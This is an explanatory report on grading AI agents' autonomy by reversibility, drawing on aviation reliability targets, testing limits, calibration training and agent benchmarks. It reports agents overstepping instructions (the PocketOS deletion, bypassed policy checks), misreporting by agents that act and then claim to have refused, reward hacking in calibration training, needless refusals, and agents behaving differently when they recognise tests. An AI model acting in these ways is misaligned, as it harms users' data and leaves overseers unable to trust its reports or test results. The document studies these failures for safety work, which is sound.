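### Schemes that tie autonomy to reversibility

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for AI systems that write, defend and attack-test software. At level 0, a person does the work, and at level 1, the system advises. At level 2, a person approves each action. At level 3, the system acts alone within limits that a person set beforehand, and people audit a sample of its actions. At level 4, the system acts, and people find out afterwards or not at all.

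The highest level allowed for an action depends on its consequence, reversibility and urgency, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence it. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important because it "converts an error into a cost". Cutting a live server off from the network can be a level 3 action if there is a tested way to restore it automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. Some decisions always stay with people, such as changing the specification or switching off a safeguard.

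A check counts in Ghanem's scheme only if the checker doesn't share the agent's blind spots. The scheme measures this by dividing the rate at which the checker misses the agent's own errors by the rate at which it misses errors from elsewhere. If a checker misses 30% of the agent's errors but 10% of errors planted by testers, the ratio is 3, and an operator who relied on the planted errors would expect a third as many failures as actually get through. This problem is likely when a language model checks the work of another copy of itself, but unlikely when the checker is a conventional program that looks up a volume's identifier.

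Ghanem defines level 3 as covering only reversible actions, but the conditions for it also admit an irreversible action that is urgent and easy to verify. The looser conditions make sense for something like posting a routine notice, but the definition is safer for deleting a database, because the agent could not undo the deletion if the check was wrong.

In *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force but not endorsed by it, Zagarella (2026) proposes that when a check fails, the evidence required for that kind of action should immediately rise by one level. The requirement falls again only after a sustained run of passes.

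| Scheme | Role of reversibility | Role of verifiability | What becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Determines which checks are available | Sets how many errors each check leaves | The check before the action |
| Ghanem | The main condition for acting alone | An independent check can raise the level | The involvement of a person |
| Partnership on AI | Irreversible actions need stronger monitoring | Not a separate factor | Monitoring before, during and after each step |
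| Zagarella | None | Results of past checks move the level | The assurance required before the action |

Partnership on AI also asks for stronger monitoring when an agent has a lasting memory or can choose and combine its own tools, because its failures are then harder to foresee. None of the four schemes gives a tested figure for how much evidence an irreversible action needs. Zagarella's feedback rule suits reversible actions, where an early failure does little harm and serves as a warning, but an irreversible action may cause a disaster the first time it fails. A long run of passes is also weak evidence about rare failures, as aviation engineers have known for decades.

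### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has an explicit schedule for how safe a system has to be. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft in the United States, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these approximate limits for each way that an airliner's systems can fail:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
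| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress or injuries among passengers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity cuts the acceptable probability by a factor of 100. A death is equally irreversible in either of the last two rows, so the schedule grades severity rather than irreversibility. To make a similar schedule for agents, an operator would have to grade each failure by the damage that remains after any recovery.

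The figure of one in a billion came from rough arithmetic. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a target of one in 10 million for all catastrophic system failures together. They later assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share of that target. An agent's operator could do the same calculation, but would need to know how many ways the agent could cause a disaster.

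*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that a requirement of one failure per billion hours isn't as extreme as it sounds. At that rate for one critical system, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Failures with a common cause count as a single failure. PocketOS would have broken this rule because one request could remove both the live data and its backups. An engineer could have seen that from the design, without estimating how often an agent would send the wrong request.

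### Why testing cannot show it

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to test whether a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If it does, testers who run one copy will wait about 1.1 million years on average for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

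Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later one takes longer to find and fixing it lowers the failure rate by less.

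Littlewood and Strigini ask what a perfect record would show. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of lasting another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without a failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running another million. Showing that it will probably last a billion hours takes a billion hours of perfect operation, unless the observer already had strong reasons to expect it. A fix can introduce a fault worse than the old one, so the record from before the fix counts for less. An agent's record surely also counts for less after a company replaces the model inside it.

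A good record with earlier products adds little evidence. If ten projects used the same development method and all succeeded, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding. That is encouraging for most purposes, but a 1 in 12 chance of failure is far higher than one in a billion.

Redundancy reduces risk less when failures tend to happen together. Two independent parts that each fail once in 100,000 hours will rarely fail in the same hour. But software fails because of design mistakes, and different teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Suppose two reviewers each miss 1 dangerous deletion in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss 1 in a million. If all their misses fall among the hardest 1% of cases, where each independently misses 1 in 10, both will miss 1 in 10,000.

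Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that make few decisions and that testers can run much faster than real time. An agent that deletes storage volumes may qualify. The running example needs an error rate below 1 in 10,000. Showing this takes about 30,000 error-free trials, or three weeks at a minute each. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take about 3 billion trials, or nearly six years on 1,000 machines. Testing can therefore show that an agent meets the limit for a 500,000-dollar loss, but probably not aviation's limit for failures that cause several deaths.

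Those trials would have to run on copies of the real system. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that fast, cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the test environment is realistic and whether the program that judges the results is correct.

### What this implies for demanding proof

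A proof covers rare cases along with common ones, but its assumptions may be false, so even a proof doesn't establish a failure rate of one in a billion. Its coverage of rare cases is therefore not enough reason to require one for every irreversible action with catastrophic consequences. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini expected better tools to reduce errors in proofs, but not mismatches between the formal description and the real product.

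Their 2011 article suggests that proof is better used as evidence that a system is entirely free of a certain fault. This matters most when the system will run for a long time. An operator who is 99.9% sure of a proof and its assumptions faces a total risk from that fault of at most 1 in 1,000, even over a million actions. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10 million per action has about a 10% chance of failing over the same number of actions.

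The 99.9% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without such figures, an operator who demands billion-to-one assurance will get a number that nobody can support, whether it comes from tests or proofs.

Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts evidence that the manufacturer developed it with systematic checks for errors in the requirements, design and construction. The more severe a failure would be, the more rigorous those checks have to be. Littlewood and Strigini object that nobody has shown how low a failure rate good practice achieves. They would sometimes prefer regulators to set a weaker requirement openly and defend it as an acceptable risk. The FAA says airliners have been acceptably safe in service under its approach, which is decent evidence that it works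 for aircraft. AI agents have no comparable record, and their developers replace the underlying models far more often.

For an agent's most dangerous actions, it would be reasonable to require a proof of one narrow property, such as "no permitted request removes the last copy", and tests of the proof's assumptions on a realistic copy of the system. The operator should also make sure that no single request can cause a disaster. Data would then be lost only if a false assumption coincided with another failure. The operator shouldn't claim that these measures reduce the probability of disaster to one in a billion, because they don't establish such a figure.

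### When waiting is irreversible too

Waiting can have irreversible effects, but a rule that favours waiting assumes that it leaves things as they are. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents, for example when a company buys equipment that it can't use for anything else. Similarly, an agent that waits for approval while an attacker copies customer records allows harm that can't be undone.

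An option-value calculation handles this case correctly if it includes the cost of delay. In the earlier example, the information is worth 50 dollars, so waiting is worthwhile as long as delay costs less than that. Waiting also stops being worthwhile if the opportunity has more than a 44% chance of disappearing in the meantime. It would be a mistake to assume, without checking, that the default action costs nothing.

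Ghanem's solution for emergencies is to have a person decide in advance which reversible actions the machine may take at full speed, such as blocking a suspicious address for an hour or disconnecting a computer that is sending out data. The machine needs approval for anything else, even when there is no time to get it. This will sometimes be too strict, because an emergency may have no reversible remedy. But often there is one. For example, disconnecting a computer stops a leak as well as wiping the computer would.

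### When the bar stops useful work

If an operator demands near-certainty for every action, the agent will do almost nothing. Grading actions by reversibility reduces this problem because the strictest standard applies only to a minority of them. In the CASEL simulation, 86% of actions were read-only or reversible. CASEL sent about 62% of the irreversible ones to a person for approval, which came to fewer than two requests per run of 20 actions. An agent that mainly sends payments would have a very different mix of actions.

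An operator can demand too much evidence even for irreversible actions. Suppose the true risk of each deletion in the running example is 1 in 100,000, but the operator requires a risk of at most 1 in a million because deletion is final. Over 10,000 deletions, the company gives up 500,000 dollars in savings to avoid roughly a 10% chance of losing 500,000 dollars. The operator has counted irreversibility twice, since the 500,000-dollar loss already includes the harm of never recovering the data. A stricter requirement needs a further reason, such as doubts about the estimate, a loss that would bankrupt the company, or something useful to learn by waiting.

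Even when the operator has set the evidence requirement correctly, some actions will not meet it because nobody can get good enough evidence. The agent should not take those actions, and the work left undone is a real drawback of using it safely.

### Undo instead of evidence

In the option-value example, acting now with a 20-dollar undo is worth 88 dollars. Free, immediate, perfect information would raise that to only 90 dollars, so an operator who can add an undo has little reason to pay for better evidence.

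Being able to undo a deletion also lowers the evidence the agent needs. Suppose the hosting company keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, and restoring one costs 1,000 dollars in disruption. If someone notices every mistake in time, the agent can delete whenever the chance that the volume holds live data is below 1 in 21, compared with 1 in 10,000 without the undo. If 1% of mistakes go unnoticed, the average loss from a mistake rises to 5,990 dollars and the limit becomes about 1 in 120. If 10% go unnoticed, the limit becomes about 1 in 1,000, so even this fairly poor undo lets the agent act on evidence ten times weaker than it would need with no undo.

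An undo works only if someone notices the mistake, so it is a much better safeguard for a live booking database than for an archive that nobody opens for years. Any backups it relies on must also be out of the agent's reach, unlike those at PocketOS. Someone also has to test the recovery procedure, because until it has been run, people are only assuming that it works.

Many actions that look final can be made cancellable for a short time. A mail server can hold a message for ten minutes before sending it, and a bank can delay a large transfer until the next day. This works by delaying the action, so it has the same drawbacks as any other wait. But once a stranger has read a confidential file, no procedure can make them forget it, so an agent needs the evidence before disclosing confidential information.

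## Training an agent to keep to its rule and testing whether it does

A company can enforce a rule through a program outside the agent, such as a proof checker or a hosting company's API, that blocks any action that breaks the rule. It can also train the agent to hold back by itself. At PocketOS, the agent had only a written instruction not to delete things unasked, and it broke that instruction.

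An outside rule is necessary when a single mistake would be unacceptable and an ordinary program can recognise the dangerous action. Deleting a volume usually meets both conditions. The program works even if the agent is careless, mistaken or manipulated by malicious text. But no simple program can determine whether "clean up the old files" includes a colleague's files, or which of twenty possible lookups would expose a mistake, so the agent has to learn to judge those things. Training also makes an outside rule less disruptive, because an agent that proposes few bad actions rarely triggers it.

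### A score that makes declining worthwhile

Most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is unsure should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose adding a penalty and stating it in the question. The instructions name a confidence target $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $c$, answering earns on average

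$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $c$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should then answer, because 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. With a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points and the same model should decline, because answering would lose a point on average.

This is the expected-loss rule again. In the running example, a wrong deletion loses 10,000 times what a correct one gains, so the penalty is 10,000 points and the target is about 99.99%. The experiments on stated targets described below go no higher than 99%, and most go no higher than 90%, so they don't show how a model would behave at the target a deletion requires.

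Stating the penalty matters because different uses call for different amounts of caution. A single model can be best under every penalty if the instructions state which one applies; otherwise, a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bold one under others. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at several targets, without asking the model for a probability. They acknowledge that their score treats all errors as equally bad. An agent would need a different target for a scratch file than for a customer database.

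### Whether models respond to the stated penalty

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same group tried this on four frontier models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. All four declined more often as the target rose. But with a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

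How often smaller models abstain seems to depend on the prompt's wording and not on the numerical target. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a target of 75%, the models declined to answer 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, although a higher target should have increased it.

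A model that declines nearly every question at every target may still be following the rule, if it gives every answer less than a 50% chance of being right. Moon therefore looked for behaviour that no fixed set of probabilities could explain. For example, a model that declines a question at a target of 50% should never answer it at 90%. Without the extra line, the least consistent model failed a check of this kind on 40% of the questions, and the 12 models on average declined slightly less often at the higher target.

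Moon also gave the model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the target in the instructions, so the model didn't have to estimate anything and only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the target, the 12 models averaged 0.04. Two larger models scored 0.46 and 0.31, but raising the target in the ordinary test still barely changed how often they declined.

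*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that adding an "abstain" option to medical exam questions made models more uncertain and readier to decline. Deleting key facts from the questions had much less effect. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a model's stated confidence also helped predict whether it would decline, in all four models tested. Plausibly, models have some sense of when to decline but don't reliably adjust it to a number in the instructions.

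### Training a model to follow the number

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried the obvious remedy of training on questions with many different targets and using the penalty as the reward, but the model's behaviour hardly depended on the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a routine step in the training algorithm.

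The algorithm has the model answer each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose four answers out of eight are correct and four are wrong:

| Target | Rewards | After subtracting the average | After also dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |
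| 90% | +1 and −9 | +5 and −5 | +1 and −1 |

The last column is the same for both targets, so the model gets no sign that an error is worse when the target is 90%. This happens in every group with only two different rewards. Only a group with a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal can preserve the difference, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues drop the division. The penalty for errors then grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, and a few questions with high targets can dominate the training. They therefore multiply all the rewards at target $p$ by $(1-p)^b$. The expected reward for answering, when the chance of being right is $q$, becomes

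$$(1-p)^{b-1}(q-p),$$

which is still positive only when $q$ is above $p$. With $b=0$, the model learned to distinguish the targets but its behaviour swung sharply. With $b=1$, training was steadier but the model didn't learn the difference. The researchers got both benefits by raising $b$ gradually from 0 to 1.

As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions that the resulting 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This shows that one model can learn to follow a stated target, but 81% is well short of the 90% requested. Results also varied widely between subjects. A 30-billion-parameter version met its targets almost exactly on mathematics, but on SimpleQA Verified, a factual test, its accuracy fell short of the targets by an average of 37 percentage points. It had little of the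 knowledge that the test requires, and it too rarely declined questions it couldn't answer.

Trained caution can also depend on irrelevant wording. Moon fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on examples of when to answer at targets of 50% and 90%. At a target of 75%, which wasn't in its training, the model answered 1% of questions. When the instructions also included "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered over 93%. Training on four targets made its behaviour more orderly but didn't fix this. Moon used a simpler method than reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that He and colleagues' model has the same weakness. An operator should still test for it, because an agent's instructions contain hundreds of lines unrelated to its rule.

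### Training confidence and setting the bar elsewhere

Instead of training the model to apply a target, a developer can train it to state its confidence and have another program make the comparison. The reward for this follows from the same score. Suppose a model states confidence $p$, and the program accepts the answer whenever the target $t$ is below $p$. Multiplying the score by $1-t$ makes a correct answer worth $1-t$ and a wrong one worth $-t$. If every target from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the true chance of being right is $q$, the average reward is

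$$\int_0^p (q-t)\,dt = qp - \frac{p^2}{2}.$$

This is highest when $p=q$, so the model does best by stating its true chance. Doubling the reward gives 1 point for a correct answer, minus the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains models with this reward, which combines correctness and calibration.

The reward needs to depend on both correctness and calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that when a model was rewarded only for a small squared gap between its confidence and the outcome, or on a similar measure, its accuracy fell below 1% and its stated confidence fell to match. Such a model still earns a high reward, because giving wrong answers and stating no confidence in them is almost perfect calibration. In the same comparison,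 the reward that led to the highest accuracy produced 72%, with an average gap of 6 percentage points between confidence and success. Rewarding correctness alone produced 44% accuracy and a gap of 46 points.

Training a model to avoid errors can also stop it from learning to solve problems. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, trained models on mathematics with a strict limit on the length of their output. A model can avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by using up the limit without answering. If that penalty is as large as the reward for a correct answer, training favours not answering whenever fewer than half of the model's answers to a problem are right. In a simplified mathematical version, the model starts by solving 20% of the problems it attempts. If it attempts a quarter of all problems at first, it gradually stops attempting any, and never improves enough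 to make attempts worthwhile. If it attempts half at first, it recovers and eventually solves everything.

Chen and Li therefore reward only correct answers during training, then freeze the model and use a conformal threshold to decide which answers to submit. On one set of hard problems, this cut wrong submissions from 30.3% of problems to 5.8%, but it also held back correct answers to about 13% of problems. The model now submitted answers to only about 22% of problems, so roughly a quarter of its submissions were still wrong. The guarantee limits errors as a share of all problems rather than of submissions, and CORA's harm budget has the same weakness.

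An outside threshold guarantees that a higher target never leads to more answers, but not that the answers are good enough. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, adjusted the result using labelled questions, and had a program apply the target. This worked better than the model's own decisions at a target of 50%. But when the adjustment came from one set of trivia questions and the test from another, the program answered 29% of questions at a target of 75% and scored worse than it would have by declining them all.

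### Limiting harm on average

The scores so far set a price for each error. Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit on harm instead and lets training find the price. The developer defines a reward for useful work and a separate measure of harm, and asks for the policy that solves

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{harm}] \le d,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over runs and $d$ is the limit. A common algorithm trains the agent on reward minus $\lambda$ times harm. It raises the price $\lambda$ when average harm is above the limit and lowers it when average harm is below.

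A constraint on average harm is useful when some harm is tolerable and the developer knows how much, as with a limit on complaints or wasted computing time. It works badly for rare disasters. Suppose the limit is 50 dollars of damage per run. An agent that destroys a 500,000-dollar database in one run in 10,000 causes 50 dollars of damage per run on average, so it satisfies the constraint. If one run in 10,000 involves a volume with a misleading name, the agent can delete that volume every time and still satisfy the constraint.

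Training also has to estimate the average damage per run from samples. If the algorithm adjusts the penalty for damage after every 1,000 runs, about 90% of these batches will contain no lost database, and the penalty will fall even though the agent has not become safer. When a batch contains a loss, it averages 500 dollars of damage per run, ten times the limit, and the penalty rises sharply.

In theory, a limit of zero on average loss would forbid every harmful act, because losses can average zero only if there are none. But no finite number of runs can confirm that the average is zero, and an agent that learns by trial and error will usually have to cause some harm before the penalty has any effect. A constraint on the average can make an agent propose fewer harmful actions, but a shield or a check on each request must stop the rest.

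### What developers write down

Developers also train their models on written principles. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. It calls for special caution before potentially destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when an agent works with little supervision. It says that stopping for a person's confirmation is usually most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. Because waiting can take a lot of time, it also suggests that the model find a way to ask its question, make its choices reversible and keep working in the meantime.

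OpenAI's Model Spec has included guidance for agents since its 2025 revisions. Under this guidance, an agent should stay within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user. It should also keep side effects small, especially ones that are hard to reverse, and tell the user about them.

Both documents in effect describe an expected-loss rule in words, with a person's confirmation as an extra check. Neither sets a probability below which the agent may delete something without asking. That leaves room for judgement, which an agent needs in situations nobody foresaw, but two testers could disagree about whether a deletion broke the rule. To measure how well an agent keeps to the rule, an operator has to write a more exact one, such as "never delete a volume without first looking up which services use it".

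### Acting without the decisive record

In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a test around specifications of that kind. Each of their 656 cases lists the facts the agent must establish before it acts. To refund a duplicate charge, for example, it must find the right charge, confirm that it is a duplicate and check that it qualifies for a refund. Reading the amount of a different charge doesn't count, even if the amounts match. A program checks the record of the agent's tool calls, so an agent that skips a check can fail even if the refund is correct.

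The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models, each running in two different agent programs. The best combination of model and program succeeded in 67% of cases. The models were much better at judging an action than at preparing for one. When asked whether to allow a proposed action, block it or defer the decision, most combinations were right over 90% of the time. When the agents had to gather the evidence for a single action themselves, they acted too early in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they acted. Agents that waited until they had the evidence nearly always carried out the action correctly.

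In a further experiment, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases and ran the cases with three of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash. Withholding the record lowered the chance of acting by 37 to 45 percentage points, but the agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. With only 43 cases per model, the true rates could plausibly range from about a third to two thirds, but even a third is far too high for an irreversible action.

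A system message warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect. Surprisingly, the agents acted less often when the person making the request claimed that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. In that condition, they acted in only 6 to 10 of the 43 cases. The researchers conclude that agents respond more to a claim that conflicts with what they see than to a gap in the evidence. For an operator, this is another reason to have a program check that the record exists instead of adding another warning to the instructions.

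The tau-bench family of tests includes a simpler evidence rule. An agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and its written policy requires it to list the details of any change to a booking or order and get an explicit yes before making the change. The main score depends on whether the database ends in the right state, so an agent could skip the confirmation, make the correct change and still pass. Lin, Cao and colleagues, in their comparison of benchmarks, list no explicit requirement in tau-bench for evidence before an action. They also cite a study in which agents bypassed policy checks and still reached the correct final state.

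Tau-bench has a useful measure of consistency, the chance that an agent succeeds in every one of several attempts at the same task. An agent that asks for confirmation 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of asking every time in eight independent attempts.

### Why both kinds of error belong in the result

A test that counts only violations gives a perfect score to an agent that does nothing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by testing agents on pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act in one version, but a single change in the other means that it should refuse or ask. The change might be a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. An agent passes only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability $p$ passes with probability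 $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 17 models, passed 59.5% of the 263 pairs. On average, the models succeeded on 81% of the tasks where they should act and 59% of those where they shouldn't. They were barely more cautious when a task would change something, refusing or asking in 63% of the tasks that called for a change and 62% of those that called only for information. In 74% of the failures where the problem appeared partway through a task, the agent carried on after a tool had returned the warning sign.

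Some agents acted first and declined afterwards. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it carried out the action and then claimed to have refused. A tester who read only the agent's final message would count those runs as successes, so testers also need to check the tool calls.

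Two models with almost the same overall score can suit very different jobs. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 9.5% of the tasks where it should act and 34.6% of those where it shouldn't. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 23.5% and 21.0%. Suppose a needless refusal costs 50 dollars and a wrongful action costs 500. (This treats every failure to act as a false block, although some may have been ordinary incompetence.)

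| Share of tasks the agent should decline | Gemini 3.1 Pro, average loss per task | Claude Opus 4.7, average loss per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $6.40 | $12.70 |
| 25% | $46.80 | $35.10 |

Gemini is the better choice when nearly all tasks are safe, and Claude is better when a quarter are dangerous. Neither a violation rate nor an overall score shows this. To choose between them, an operator needs each model's two error rates and an estimate of what share of tasks will be dangerous.

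### What 30,000 clean trials show

If an agent breaks its rule with probability $r$ in each trial, its chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without a violation is $(1-r)^n$. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which this chance would be 5%:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 30,000 trials, the limit is about 1 in 10,000. The true rate could be zero, but it could also be 1 in 20,000. An agent with that rate has a 22% chance of completing all the trials without breaking the rule, but would break it about 50 times over a million actions.

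A single violation makes the same claim much more expensive to establish:

| Violations in the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

These figures assume that the tester sets the number of trials in advance. A tester who keeps adding trials after each violation until the result looks good enough has less than 95% confidence in it.

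The trials also have to give the agent a chance to break the rule. If only 300 of the 30,000 tasks involve a volume that the agent might wrongly delete, the test shows only that the violation rate for such volumes is below 1 in 100. Similarly, running 300 scenarios 100 times each produces 30,000 trials, but if the agent does much the same thing each time, the tester has learned about little more than 300 situations.

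Averages can also hide a decline within a long run. In their survey of uncertainty in agents, Lin and colleagues found that combining results from all stages of a run hid overconfidence that appeared only at late stages. A test of short tasks would miss this overconfidence.

### When the agent recognises the test

All of this assumes that the agent behaves in the test as it would at work. Suppose it recognises a share $a$ of the test cases and follows the rule perfectly in those. In the rest, it breaks the rule at its real rate $r$. The tester then observes a rate of only $(1-a)r$, and a clean record over $n$ trials gives the limit

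$$r \lesssim \frac{3}{(1-a)\,n}.$$

If the agent recognises 90% of 30,000 cases as tests, the test counts as only 3,000 trials, and the limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every case, a clean record is no evidence of how it behaves at work, and more trials of the same kind won't help. The tester usually doesn't know $a$.

An agent may act more cautiously in tests without intending to deceive anyone, because training on many artificial tasks may have taught it that a certain style of task calls for caution. Testers can reduce this problem by building cases from real work, with real file names and the usual clutter, and by intercepting the dangerous request just before it takes effect. They can also compare how often the agent breaks its rule in cases that look artificial and in cases that don't. If it breaks the rule more often in the realistic cases, the overall rate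 underestimates how often it would do so in real use.

An outside check doesn't depend on what the agent believes about its situation. A program that blocks an agent from deleting a volume still in use works the same way in a test and in production. This makes its test results easier to trust, provided the tests cover the ways an agent might get around it.

### Testing again after a failure

A developer can require a model to pass tests like these before release. Suppose a new model keeps going beyond its authorised tasks, so the developer holds it back, fixes it and tests it again. This is sensible, but a pass becomes weaker evidence with each new attempt, just as searching through many plans can turn up a harmful one that a judge approves. If a test wrongly passes an unsafe model 10% of the time and its errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five unsafe versions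 passes.

A pass is more convincing if the developer keeps some test cases out of the repair process, uses them only for the final decision, and publishes how many earlier versions failed.
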